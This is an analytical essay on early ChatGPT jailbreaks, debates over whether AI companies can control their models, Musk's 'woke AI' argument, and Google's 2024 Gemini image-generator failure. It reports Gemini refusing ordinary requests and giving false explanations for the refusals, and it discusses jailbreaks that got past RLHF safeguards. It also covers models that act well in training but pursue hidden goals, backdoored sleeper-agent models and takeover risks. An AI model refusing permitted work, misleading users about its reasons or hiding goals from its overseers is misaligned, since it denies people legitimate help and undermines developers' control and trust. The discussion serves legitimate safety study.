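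## ChatGPT's refusals and the argument that companies cannot control their models

On 12 December 2022, twelve days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the leading AI companies could not control their own models. He treated ChatGPT's refusals as a test of whether a company could make a model do what it wanted, and he thought OpenAI had failed. He disagreed with the many safety advocates who regarded rules on offensive text as a separate project, run by people with different politics.

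### Alexander's argument from the jailbreaks

Alexander had recently written about an experiment at Redwood Research, whose staff tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. They had to find and correct about 6,000 bad answers just to halve the failure rate, and people who worded their prompts cleverly could still get violent scenes.

If every further 6,000 corrections halved the rate again, a model that began by failing once in 100 requests would fail about once in 100,000 after 60,000 corrections. At ten million requests a day, it would still fail about 100 times daily. Alexander suspected that the rate might never reach zero.

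OpenAI used the same basic method, RLHF, on ChatGPT. Journalists had embarrassed other companies by getting chatbots to produce racist text, so OpenAI had a strong reason to prevent this. Alexander thought it had made a remarkable effort, but within days users still got ChatGPT to produce offensive text and instructions for crimes. Some of the requests that worked were too strange to persuade any human, so he doubted that ChatGPT was merely imitating racist people in its training data. He told readers who didn't care about racist chatbots that they should still worry if leading companies couldn't control their models.

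ChatGPT could explain why an answer was wrong and then give that answer, although some people had expected a more intelligent AI to behave better because it would understand what its makers wanted. Alexander had heard rumours that unreleased models did slightly better, and he didn't rule it out. He would have worried less if the companies had been saving a better control method for AIs that would one day run vital infrastructure, but people at the companies admitted to him that they had none.

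Finally, he argues that RLHF could fail on future systems. It corrects only the failures that people see, so an AI that understood its situation could behave well during training and pursue other goals later. Developers also could not collect thousands of failures to learn from if a single one would be disastrous.

### Helpful, true and inoffensive answers

Alexander didn't know what instructions OpenAI had given its raters, but he guessed that they rewarded answers for being helpful, true and inoffensive. These aims can conflict. One of his examples was the question of whether men are taller than women. They are, on average, and few people would mind a chatbot saying so. But the question resembles others that invite sexist answers, and ChatGPT avoided the true answer.

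A simple points system shows how training could cause this. The numbers below are invented, and real raters usually rank whole answers rather than scoring each quality separately.

| Answer | Helpful | True | Inoffensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, on average | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| No, there is no average difference | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes, on average, but many women are taller than many men | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

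The false answer scores one point higher than the blunt true one, so training would push the model towards it. If the penalty for offence were less than two points, the blunt answer would score higher than the false one. The third answer scores highest, but the model has to produce it before training can reinforce it. Even if the raters never saw this question, a model that has lost points for other comparisons of the sexes may avoid this one too.

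Helpfulness can conflict with truth in the same way. When ChatGPT didn't know something, it often made up a confident answer, which looks more helpful than admitting ignorance. Alexander warned that careless training would push a model from one fault to another. If raters punish unhelpful answers, it will produce more false ones, and if they punish false answers, it may produce more offensive ones. He didn't think the problem was impossible to solve, since some people manage to be helpful, truthful and polite at once.

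In the comments, one reader blamed the left for the height answer and said that nobody who denies such facts can do good biology. Another thought OpenAI, like every other American organisation, wanted to avoid trouble over racist output. Alexander's explanation is compatible with either motive.

### A common technical problem

Alexander concluded that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them "need to get on the same side right away", because neither group could get what it wanted while companies couldn't control their models. Häggström quoted this conclusion in 2024 and wholeheartedly agreed, except that he thought Alexander's mention of AI killing people "in twenty years" was too relaxed.

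Paul Christiano took a similar view of the technical problem in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), which counts it as misalignment when a model says offensive things that its company doesn't want it to say. Researchers can test alignment methods on such failures, and he hoped this would help prevent an AI takeover later. But he wanted people to judge alignment separately from how companies used it. He wrote that if alignment succeeded, developers could decide whether their systems produced sexual content or commented on politics, and as an alignment researcher he took no side on those decisions.

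Casper wanted safety researchers to cooperate more closely with people who work on present harms. He argued that work on present-day systems would produce tools and laws that people could reuse against larger dangers. For example, rules that let people seek compensation for discriminatory AI would create a bureaucracy that could slow the release of risky systems. Christiano had worried that inoffensive chatbots would turn people against alignment, but Casper thought safety researchers did more damage by ignoring people who work on present harms.

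One reader of Casper's post argued instead that people worried about extinction would have more influence if they kept their distance from those working on present harms, because the people building AI saw most of that group as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". This advice was about reputation and could be sound even if both groups needed the same technical solution.

### Objections to Alexander's argument

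When a user tricks a chatbot into writing a slur, the model does what the user wants instead of what the company wants. In the scenarios that frighten safety researchers, a model pursues a goal that nobody asked for. Stopping every trick would not rule out a hidden goal, and a model could be easy to trick even if it had no goals. Christiano thought a takeover was most plausible when people use a model as an agent, meaning that a computer carries out the model's text as commands and the model chooses the text to bring about some result. ChatGPT mostly answered questions when it was released.

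Alexander's evidence supports only part of his argument. The jailbreaks showed that RLHF, as OpenAI had used it, did not reliably produce the behaviour OpenAI wanted. They didn't show that ChatGPT was hiding anything, and Alexander himself said it wasn't intelligent enough to plan a way around its training. He based his claim about later systems on reasoning about what a more intelligent AI would do.

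It is also unclear how hard OpenAI had tried. At the launch, the company warned that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". Much of the information was easy to find with a search engine, so OpenAI may have accepted some failures in order to release early. Some LessWrong users thought it had put more effort into making its models smarter, which would earn more money. Even so, OpenAI would probably have fixed the problem if it could have done so easily, since every published failure was bad publicity.

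A reader of Alexander's essay suggested removing unwanted material from the training data. This might have made ChatGPT harder to trick, but a model trained without information about dangerous chemicals would be less useful to a chemistry student or a crime novelist.

Other critics feared that better control would help censors. "AI developers do not share my values," one reader told Christiano, adding that an AI aligned to its developers would certainly not do what the reader wanted, while an unaligned one might. Another reader imagined a handful of companies training their models in the same ideology and gaining more cultural power than universities or newspapers have. The argument also appeals to people on the left. The technology publication Reboot wrote that when people talk about what "we" want from AI, "we" for the moment means private companies.

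Christiano replied that people often buy good products from companies whose values they don't share, and that competition would give customers a choice. He also pointed out that developers already have cruder ways to change what a model says, so a failure to solve alignment would not prevent censorship. He argued that anyone who fears AI will strengthen their political opponents should oppose its development rather than hope that nobody will be able to control it.

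His answer depends on enough competitors having different rules. It also does not account for an exception to Alexander's conclusion that nobody was getting what they wanted, since people who wanted an uncensored chatbot got one whenever OpenAI's training failed. Better control could unite people who fear racist AI with people who fear extinction, but it gives opponents of content rules a reason not to join them.

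### How well refusals hold in 2026

Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its publicity problem. He thought chatbots might become about as secure as ordinary computer systems within months or years. Spies and a few obsessives can break into those systems, but everyone else uses them as intended.

This was a fairly good prediction. Leading chatbots now refuse clearly dangerous or abusive requests much more consistently than ChatGPT did in its first weeks, and getting around their safeguards usually takes more skill and time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attacks meant to produce harmful output had become harder but still sometimes worked. The safeguards' reliability also varies between companies, and people who download a model's weights can often remove its refusals altogether.

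The improvement weakens Alexander's claim that companies can't control what their chatbots say, but it has less bearing on his fears about superintelligence. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes OpenAI's 2023 explanation that RLHF depends on people supervising the AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems "much smarter than us". A rater can recognise a slur, for example, but may not be able to tell whether a superhuman AI's plan is safe.

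### Musk on "woke" AI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly out of fear of AI, and left its board in 2018. He bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed most of its trust and safety staff. According to New York magazine, as quoted by Pitt Cyber, he saw the people who set ChatGPT's rules as similar to those employees.

On 16 December 2022, four days after Alexander's essay, Musk replied to a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (Prakash, 2023), Altman had complained about users who coaxed racist and sexist answers out of his company's AI and then took offence at them. Musk answered that training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie" was a deadly danger.

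Others in the safety camp had complained that content filters distracted people from the risk of extinction or hurt AI safety's reputation. Musk claimed that the training behind these filters was itself a danger to human life. He worried about what would happen if OpenAI's training succeeded in controlling ChatGPT, whereas Alexander worried because it had failed to.

Over the following months, Musk drew attention to answers he considered biased. In February 2023, a Twitter user asked ChatGPT whether someone should say a racial slur, with nobody there to hear it, to stop a bomb from killing people. ChatGPT said no, because using a slur is never morally acceptable. Musk replied, "Concerning." That month, users also found that ChatGPT would not write a poem praising Donald Trump but would write one about Joe Biden, as Fortune (2023) reported.

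Musk proposed an alternative in an April interview with Tucker Carlson on Fox News. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reports that he called for AI regulation, warned that AI could destroy humanity, and said he was worried that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct". According to TechCentral, he also accused the company of "training the AI to lie". He said his own "TruthGPT" would try to understand the nature of the universe. Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (2023) quotes him as saying this might be "the best path to safety", because such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans if "we are an interesting part of the universe".

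### Whether "woke" training is deadly

Musk never set out the argument in full, but it seems to need these steps:

1. Companies train models to give answers that progressives approve of.
2. Some of those answers are false, so the training teaches models to lie.
3. A powerful AI that has learned to lie could kill people.
4. An AI that mainly wants the truth would let humanity live.

Alexander's height example gives the second step some support, but Musk's own examples are weaker. Refusing to praise Trump while praising Biden is unfair, but it involves no false statement. The answer about the bomb is a moral judgement that most people would find absurd, not a lie about a fact. Some answers that Musk dislikes may also be correct. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *The Road to MechaHitler* that language models usually summarise expert opinion fairly well on subjects such as climate and economic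 policy, and that Republicans call the results left-wing because their party rejects the experts' views.

Rewarding a model for false answers could teach it to put approval ahead of accuracy, which would be a safety problem. Christiano expected honesty to become more important as AI systems grew too capable for people to check their claims. But politics is only one cause. A model rewarded for confident guesses also learns to say false things, even about subjects on which the left and right agree. Saying something false about height is also very different from hiding a plan to take power, and Musk offered no evidence that one leads to the other.

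Musk described the fourth step more fully in July 2023, when he presented his new company, xAI. He wanted an AI that was "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He thought this was safer than programming morality into it, which raises the question of "whose morality". He also worried that teaching an AI to be good makes it easy to turn the AI into the opposite, an idea known as the Waluigi effect after the evil double of a video-game hero.

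Alexander was sympathetic in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He found it "creepy" to give an AI the morality of one culture and feared it could prevent moral progress. But he thought Musk's plan to build a curious AI would be dangerous if it worked. He pointed out that scientists are curious about fruit flies and usually harm them. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or lose interest in people once it had studied them.

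He also doubted that anyone could build such an AI on purpose. Suppose xAI rewards a model whenever it seems curious, and the model searches for lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to value discovery as people do, or it may have learned to pursue complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training, so the developers can't tell from the rewards which one the model has.

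Alexander's alternative was an AI that follows orders. If Musk ordered such an AI to be curious and it began dissecting people, he could tell it to stop, but he would have no such control over an AI whose only goal was curiosity. On the Waluigi effect, Alexander noted that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and he had never seen it start praising Hitler as a result, though this was only his own experience with one chatbot.

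Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached a similar conclusion about Musk's plan in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence. They accept his complaint about content rules, saying that companies' efforts at "AI brand safety" produce "mealy-mouthed AIs" and may bias some answers. But they think training a young AI to talk like a press office has little effect on what it will want as a superintelligence. Even if it did come to value truth above everything else, they expect it would kill people, because keeping humans happy and free is not an efficient way to discover truths.

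Musk has kept to his position. After a news report linked heavy use of ChatGPT to a murder-suicide, he wrote that AI must be "maximally truthful-seeking" to be safe (quoted in Complex's *ChatGPT Murder-Suicide*). He was accusing ChatGPT of talking a man into killing, which has nothing to do with progressive politics.

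## Google Gemini's image generator, February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard, the ability to generate images of people. Google withdrew the feature three weeks later, after Gemini had drawn Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms and refused requests for images of white people. Conservatives had been complaining about "woke AI" since ChatGPT's first months, and the incident gave them an example that was easy to understand. Some AI safety writers thought it was evidence of a worse problem than political bias.

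### From the first screenshots to Pichai's memo

Screenshots of Gemini's images began to spread on Tuesday 20 February. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, names the writer Frank J. Fleming as the first to post them. On Wednesday, the account End Wokeness posted Gemini's versions of Vikings, the pope and America's founding fathers. Reason's *AI Contracts Woke Mind Virus* (2024) reproduced them. Phan's *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* also lists a request for German soldiers of 1943. Other users got a Black George Washington.

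Fortune (2024) reported that Gemini also refused requests that specified white people. Brown writes in *What Google Gemini's Race Controversy Really Means* that users could get a Black pope but not a white one.

Some readers doubted the screenshots because people often trick chatbots into saying something awful and then post the result. Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, wrote in Pirate Wires (2024) that he had assumed they were fake until he tried a few requests himself. No tricks were needed to produce such images, and the statistician Nate Silver pointed out that drawing groups such as Vikings or ice hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case".

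Google first responded on Wednesday 21 February. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, the company said that generating a wide range of people was generally good because people around the world use Gemini, but that it was "missing the mark here". The next day, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The New York Post put the story on its cover, which House Republicans shared with the caption "Joe Biden's America".

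Over the following days, users also complained about Gemini's written answers. On Tuesday 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in a memo that some answers had "offended our users and shown bias". *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (Albergotti, 2024) first reported the memo. According to Michigan Public (2024), Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

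In early March, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "definitely messed up", as Fortune's *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (2024) reported. That August, Google let some paying users generate images of people again, using a newer model.

### The two faults Google named

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the day after the pause, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained the errors. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want every picture to show the same ethnicity. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

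Raghavan says Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range makes no sense. He says the model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it misread them as sensitive.

The formula for women CEOs in DALL-E 2, *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, also explains the first fault. Here *a* is the share of requests that get an added word such as "Black" or "Asian", and *p* is how often the image model draws a non-white person without such a word. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that *p* is 10% for dog walkers and almost zero for German soldiers in 1943. It also assumes that each request produces four pictures, with the words added separately to each.

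| Share of pictures with an added word | Non-white dog walkers | Non-white German soldiers | Requests for soldiers with at least one wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 34% |
| 40% | 46% | 40% | 87% |

For the soldiers, *p* is zero, so the error rate equals *a*. Any value of *a* high enough to make a real difference to the dog walkers will show absurd images to most users who ask for soldiers. No single value would have solved this for Google. The software has to choose *a* separately for each request, and set it to zero when the user's request or the historical context already determines who should appear.

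Some of Gemini's results were even more lopsided than the last row of the table. Platformer described a request for German soldiers from the 1930s that produced no white soldiers at all. Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, offers a possible reason. Citing anonymous people close to the project, he describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A user asks for a picture in the chat, and Gemini passes the request to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite such requests.
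2. The smaller model turns one request into several. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat.
3. Software checks the new requests against rules on subjects such as self-harm, children and real people.
4. The image model draws the pictures, and the software checks them again before the user sees them.

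None of the three mechanics in Solana's example is white. If the rewriting model treated soldiers the same way, *a* was close to 100%. Google had reportedly trained the rewriting model on examples from another language model, prompted with several pages of instructions about diversity. A model trained this way imitates its examples, so if few of them involved history, it would have had little chance to learn when to leave a request unchanged. Solana doesn't say what the examples contained.

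Users could sometimes reveal the added words by asking for a picture that included a sign, as they had with DALL-E 2. A LessWrong reader compared this to a well-known database security flaw, in which a program combines its own commands with the user's text and can no longer distinguish between them.

The second fault Raghavan named, excessive caution, explains less. A model that was only overcautious about race should have refused to draw a Black pope as well as a white one. Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who had adopted "AI notkilleveryoneism", liked the principles in Google's statement but called its account of the causes "highly disingenuous". He thought Google was dodging responsibility for the refusals and hadn't explained how it could have failed to notice them. He was also unimpressed by the argument that Gemini has users all over the world. He wrote that Gemini had his location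 and could have used it to choose whom to draw.

### Mowshowitz's five reasons

Mowshowitz published a long post about Gemini on the day of the pause. He agreed that image models show the most common version of a thing too often and that companies should correct this. He had run into this problem, the opposite of Gemini's, with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which did not follow his request for a table of executives, half of them women. He also thanked Google for shutting the feature down quickly even though this made the company look stupid. But he gave five reasons why even people who weren't bothered by the pictures should care about the incident.

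One argument was that prohibition tends to fail, because many people will switch to products that allow anything if careful companies refuse to make harmless pictures and mislead users about why. Platformer made a similar argument and mentioned Gab, a right-wing social network that had just launched dozens of chatbots, some of them instructed to deny the Holocaust.

Mowshowitz also argued that Google had released one of the world's most advanced models while it was "obviously misaligned". Scott Alexander had made a similar argument about ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had mostly failed when users tried to trick it, whereas Gemini failed on ordinary requests and came from a company known for its caution. Mowshowitz doubted the objection that Google's safety or ethics staff had got exactly what they wanted, since they could hardly have wanted Black Nazis. If they had, he thought that would be a failure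 too, because being able to control an AI doesn't help if the people in control choose badly.

His third reason, the one most closely tied to the quarrel with AI ethics, was that "the 'ethicists' could bring us all down with them." He thought society would soon need restrictions on AI for several purposes, from stopping deepfakes to preventing extinction, and that these would need support from across the political spectrum. If people associated restrictions with Gemini's pictures, and especially if they saw the restrictions as "woke", they might oppose all of them.

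Yitz had given a similar warning about DALL-E 2 in 2022, with a handful of tweets as evidence. Mowshowitz had little more evidence. He wrote that he had seen someone make this mistake only once so far, and that AI had been lucky to avoid a partisan divide. Part of his prediction came true when a US government order against "woke AI" mentioned the pictures. But an order about political bias doesn't show that anyone turned against rules on catastrophic risk because of Gemini.

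The prediction also depends on who deserves the blame. The quotation marks around "ethicists" suggest that Mowshowitz doubted the people responsible were really ethicists, but a reader unfamiliar with the field would probably conclude that AI ethics had caused the problem. He had no evidence that AI ethics researchers had designed the feature.

Mowshowitz's fourth concern was that Gemini's written answers had similar faults. He thought that if the teams that wrote the image generator's instructions had also trained the text model, people should expect the same bias in its answers, where it would be harder to see.

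Finally, Mowshowitz thought Google was teaching its models to deceive. When a user asked for a white drill rapper, Gemini refused on the grounds that drill has roots in particular communities, but it drew a female drill rapper holding a gun. Mowshowitz was sure it would have refused the white rapper whatever the history of the music, so he considered its explanation a lie. He linked this to Alexander's parable of lightning, in which a society that insists on one false belief ends up protecting it with others.

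He also compared Gemini to the models in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper from Anthropic. The researchers trained models to behave well until a particular trigger prompted them to do something harmful, and found that ordinary safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Critics had replied that the researchers trained the models to deceive on purpose, and that companies could avoid doing the same. Mowshowitz answered that people reward small deceptions all the time, and that Google was now doing so with its best model.

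The comparison is loose. The Anthropic models' behaviour appeared only with the trigger, while Gemini's was visible to anyone who asked for a picture of a Viking, and Google stopped it within two days. Much of the trouble with the pictures apparently came from software around the image model, which could have caused it without changing what the model had learned. The false explanations for refusals are better evidence because the text model produced them itself.

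### Why an accident might be worse news

In a second post on 27 February, Mowshowitz concluded that the most important lessons of the incident "have nothing to do with the culture war" and are about how people direct and control AI.

He took this argument largely from a popular thread by Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit. Wong assumed that Google had never meant to put a diverse group of people into Nazi uniforms, and he thought the lack of intent made the problem much bigger. Google could replace or overrule staff who had wanted those pictures, but if nobody wanted them, one of the world's leading AI companies had given its system a fairly reasonable instruction, got a ridiculous result, and failed to catch it before the launch. New managers with different politics could make the same mistake with a different instruction. Wong therefore asked people to put aside the question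 of wokeness.

Silver disagreed with the premise. He thought Gemini was behaving exactly as instructed, and he was puzzled that such a large company had approved it. Mowshowitz thought this objection had some force, because anyone who tells a system to add diversity to every picture, whether or not it makes sense, should be able to predict the result. He suspected some mixture of Google not fully realising what Gemini would draw and misjudging how people would react, and he found no combination comforting.

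Other readers said Google could easily fix the problem, and Mowshowitz agreed that it could improve matters quickly. He suggested leaving the user's request alone at first, asking the text model how often one would expect to see, say, a woman or an Asian person in that setting, and then adjusting the pictures accordingly. This would need one extra query per request, and he guessed that he and a single engineer could build a version in a day that worked about 99% of the time. He thought it would be extremely hard to reach 99.99% with little extra computing while users were trying to defeat it.

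A 1% failure rate is acceptable for pictures of Vikings but not for child sexual abuse images, which companies prevent by blocking a broad range of pictures, including many harmless ones. Mowshowitz doubted that future dangers would have such clear boundaries. He also took little comfort in a fix that was available but that Google hadn't used. Google was rushing to catch up with OpenAI, and he expected companies to rush when the stakes were higher too.

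The incident is stronger evidence about companies than about the technical difficulty of alignment, because Google's engineers could read the diversity instructions and turn the feature off without resistance from the model. The scenarios that worry safety researchers most involve goals that nobody wrote down and testers can't see. Wong's argument still holds for instructions, since people who fail to foresee the effects of a simple instruction may do no better with a complicated one.

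In this second post, Mowshowitz wrote that there was excellent research both in AI ethics and on preventing extinction, and that algorithmic bias was a real problem worth working on. He said some people did that job well, while those who worked on Gemini had either done it badly or chosen to do "a very different job".

Mowshowitz was harsher about Google's choice of Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher, as head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, which was forming a new organisation of that name that week. After listening to her introductory talk, he wrote that she did not appear to know why alignment was necessary, and he feared that Google had decided AI safety and alignment meant AI ethics. But Dragan had co-written *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which examines a classic question in AI safety, when a robot would let a person switch it off.

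### Mitchell's reply for AI ethics

Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired as co-leader of its Ethical AI team three years earlier, answered the critics in Time. Some of them had called the whole field of AI ethics an embarrassment. She argued that Gemini showed what happens when a company doesn't apply the field's lessons.

In Mitchell's account, people who do this work well first list a product's foreseeable uses, including harmful ones, and then ask what the product should do in each case. Someone who asks for a picture might want historical accuracy, an imaginary scene with a varied cast, or material for abuse, and the request may not make clear which. She wrote that Gemini seemed to treat all of these as one use. She saw the same failure behind the fake pornographic pictures of Taylor Swift that had spread a few weeks earlier, although in that case the generator had been too permissive.

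In a Twitter thread that Mowshowitz discussed, she described a system that tries to work out what the user intends. It would show people history when they want history and an idealised world when they want that, and it would learn from feedback. It would refuse only harmful requests, such as deepfakes, and would not treat asking for a person of a particular race as harmful. Ideally, the company would correct the training data so that nobody had to alter the requests, though she acknowledged that this is difficult and expensive.

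Mowshowitz called the system "eminently reasonable" and close to what he wanted himself. He and Mitchell disagreed about Google's intentions. Mitchell saw mainly incompetence, while Mowshowitz thought Google had deliberately classed some ordinary requests as harmful and overridden what users plainly wanted. He also noted that people would argue about which idealised world should be the default when a user hasn't specified one.

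Mitchell had a reputation to defend, but she had supported this principle years before the Gemini controversy. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper on which she was lead author, proposed that developers publish a short document with each model stating its intended and unsuitable uses. A team that had carefully filled one in for Gemini would probably have thought of historical pictures.

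Her explanation of why Google failed is weaker. She wrote that people skilled at foreseeing how technology will be used tend to have less power in technology companies than engineers, and her "guess" was that this had happened with Gemini. She had left Google three years earlier and offered no inside information. Dave Willner, who had recently led trust and safety at OpenAI, made a similar guess to Platformer. He called Google's method inelegant and thought its staff probably lacked the resources to do the job properly in the time available.

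Mitchell supported the feature's aim. She thought the developers were right to worry about showing too many white people in positive or neutral roles, and she hoped technology executives would become as diverse as the people in Gemini's pictures. Readers who consider that aim political will see her politics in the article, but she objected to Gemini's Vikings for the same reason as other critics.

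Mitchell also suggested an explanation that has little to do with ideology. In 2015, Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, which did lasting damage to the company's reputation. She wrote that Google could easily foresee another scandal about bias against Black people, but that foreseeing one about historical accuracy took more thought. A concern for brand safety would explain why Google prepared so thoroughly for the first kind of scandal but not the second.

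### Solana and Thompson on Google's politics

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, normally avoids the culture war. When the complaints concerned only pictures, he accused Google of rewriting history out of fear of bad press. A few days later, he changed his mind because of Gemini's written answers. Gemini wouldn't help promote meat or write a brief in favour of fossil fuels. It described accelerationism as a violent ideology, and it gave no clear answer on whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality, a rule on how internet providers treat traffic, had caused more harm.

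Silver summed up these opinions as those of "the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors". Thompson argued that a timid company wouldn't express them so openly. He compared Google to Microsoft, whose staff held a mock funeral for the iPhone in 2010 because years of dominance had convinced them they would win. He thought Google's search monopoly had similarly convinced some employees that they had a right to tell users what to believe. He wanted the company to remove employees who used its power for their "political program", along with the managers who had let them, up to and including Pichai. He also wanted governments to leave room for open-source models, so that people could choose a different viewpoint.

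The written answers are mixed evidence for this. Some suggest that Gemini avoided making judgments about anything. When Mowshowitz asked whether it is right to tell the truth, Gemini called the question complex. A model that hedges on everything will also hedge on Hitler, even though no political party is undecided about him.

The better evidence for political bias comes from pairs of opposite requests, as in the hiring audits. Gemini would argue that people's rights come from a social contract but not that they come from God, and it argued against having children much more readily than for it. But some of the differences were odd, such as explaining why the country singer Hank Williams was better than his son but not the reverse, or helping with one cryptocurrency but not another.

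Gemini probably did lean left in February 2024, but these viral posts can't show how far. Users had chosen the examples because they were outrageous, the same question could be refused one moment and answered the next, and Google was changing the model as users posted. Mowshowitz mentioned one systematic attempt to measure Gemini's politics, which found that things were not so bad overall, though he suspected that such tests missed the worst of it.

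Timidity and politics may also be the same explanation. A company that fears criticism from left-wing journalists and employees more than criticism from the right will be more careful to avoid offending the left, even if its managers have no political programme. One LessWrong reader thought this could be a sensible strategy. The reader argued that Google was certain to face complaints whatever it released, and that an uproar about wokeness would fade in a few weeks, while one about racist or dangerous answers might lead to regulation.

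Solana first gave a political explanation, writing on 21 February that the problem was what Google had trained its AI to do. On 4 March he published the results of interviews with Google employees, who told him that the personnel department discouraged phrases such as "build ninja" and that managers considered race and sex in promotions. He described the department as obsessed with left-wing dogma, but he now called "woke lunacy" a symptom of larger problems, chiefly that nobody was in charge. He wrote that teams worked in isolation, employees were afraid to challenge any established process, and the activists had influence because no one else exercised any.

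Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, interviewed former employees, who blamed a culture that put diversity ahead of excellence. One recalled policing his own words and actions every day. Such accounts help explain why an employee who saw a Black Nazi in testing might have kept quiet. They don't show that anyone intended the picture, so they can't establish the title's claim that it wasn't a mistake.

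Phan, who had earlier co-written the critique of DALL-E 2's hidden words, considered the uproar a case of white paranoia. She connected it to the 2017 memo in which James Damore, then a Google engineer, accused the company of reverse discrimination. Some of the reaction was paranoid, but Google admitted that Gemini had wrongly refused requests, so complaints about the refusals had a factual basis.

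### The teams behind the feature

Google has not said who wrote the diversity instructions or who approved the launch. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous employees, whose accounts are not entirely consistent.

Solana's sources said that people throughout the product organisation accepted the rewriting system, but that the Responsible AI team championed it. They described Trust and Safety as more pragmatic. If they were right, a team doing something close to AI ethics pushed for the feature, and Mitchell's defence of the field doesn't cover Google's own staff. One person close to the project said that diversity took up "probably half of our engineering hours". Others said that the Gemini team had been warned before the launch about "overdiversification" and knew that the system made even ordinary pictures worse. Nobody Solana interviewed could name a person responsible.

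A former employee told nearly the opposite story in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. The source said Google's leaders stopped caring about fairness and bias in their rush to compete after ChatGPT appeared. The source also claimed that reviewers had judged Google's chatbot unsafe to release, and that Jen Gennai, the director of the Responsible Innovation group, edited their findings before passing them to senior managers. Gennai said her decision was sound because the product was a preview, which typically wouldn't go through the standard review steps. Google replied that the claims were old, came from one former employee, and misrepresented how it launches products.

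The Fox account mostly concerns Bard in 2023, before it could generate pictures of people, so it can't directly explain Gemini's pictures, but the working arrangement it describes might. Fairness specialists worked under different managers from the people building the products, and nothing forced the two groups to cooperate. A product team could decline a test that reviewers asked for. Some reviewers had no technical background, and Google tracked the reviews with an online form that sent no reminders. A product team could therefore spend a great deal of time on diversity without consulting anyone who had studied how to do it, which would reconcile the Fox source with Solana's.

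Responsible Innovation had checked projects against Google's published AI principles until Google broke the group up and moved most of it into Trust and Safety. The Fox source said that risk assessments then shifted from how a model might affect users to how it might hurt the business. The move put people who had done ethics reviews in the same department as those who enforce content rules, so an outsider looking at Google's organisation chart could understandably have mistaken one kind of work for the other.

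*Building for our AI future*, Pichai's note to staff that April, said only that Google had "recently" moved some responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing. The transfer may have come too late to affect the image generator, or just when someone should have been reviewing it. The note also announced that Google was moving the Responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models.

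Google's trust and safety staff did much of the work of fixing Gemini. Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) reported on 1 March that a manager had asked trust and safety employees to stand by over the weekend for "rapid adversarial testing" of Gemini. That week Google was also laying off a few people from one trust and safety team of about 250, though none who worked directly on Gemini. Bloomberg wrote that people responsible for making Google's AI safe and accurate had felt powerless over the previous year as the company released products faster. This gives Mitchell's guess some support, but Bloomberg relied on unnamed employees and cited no specific decision about the pictures.

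Google has continued to move such teams around. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that about 90 people were moving from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy, and that some employees feared for the team's independence. The headline calls it an AI safety team, but the article calls it a responsibility team. It isn't clear how many of its members, if any, worked on Gemini's image generator in 2024.

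Google has not disclosed several facts that would help decide between the explanations. It has not published the pages of diversity instructions, so outsiders can't check whether they included an exception for history that the smaller model failed to learn. If they did, Wong's reading of the incident as an accident would look much stronger. Google also has not released its pre-launch test results or said who received the warnings that Solana's sources described. Nor has it explained whether someone instructed Gemini to refuse requests for images of white people or whether the refusals resulted from training meant for something else.

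## How "woke AI" became federal policy, 2023–2026

The investor Marc Andreessen described work on AI risk as a path to censorship eight months before Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Republican politicians made similar accusations during the 2024 election campaign, and in July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

### Andreessen on "trust and safety"

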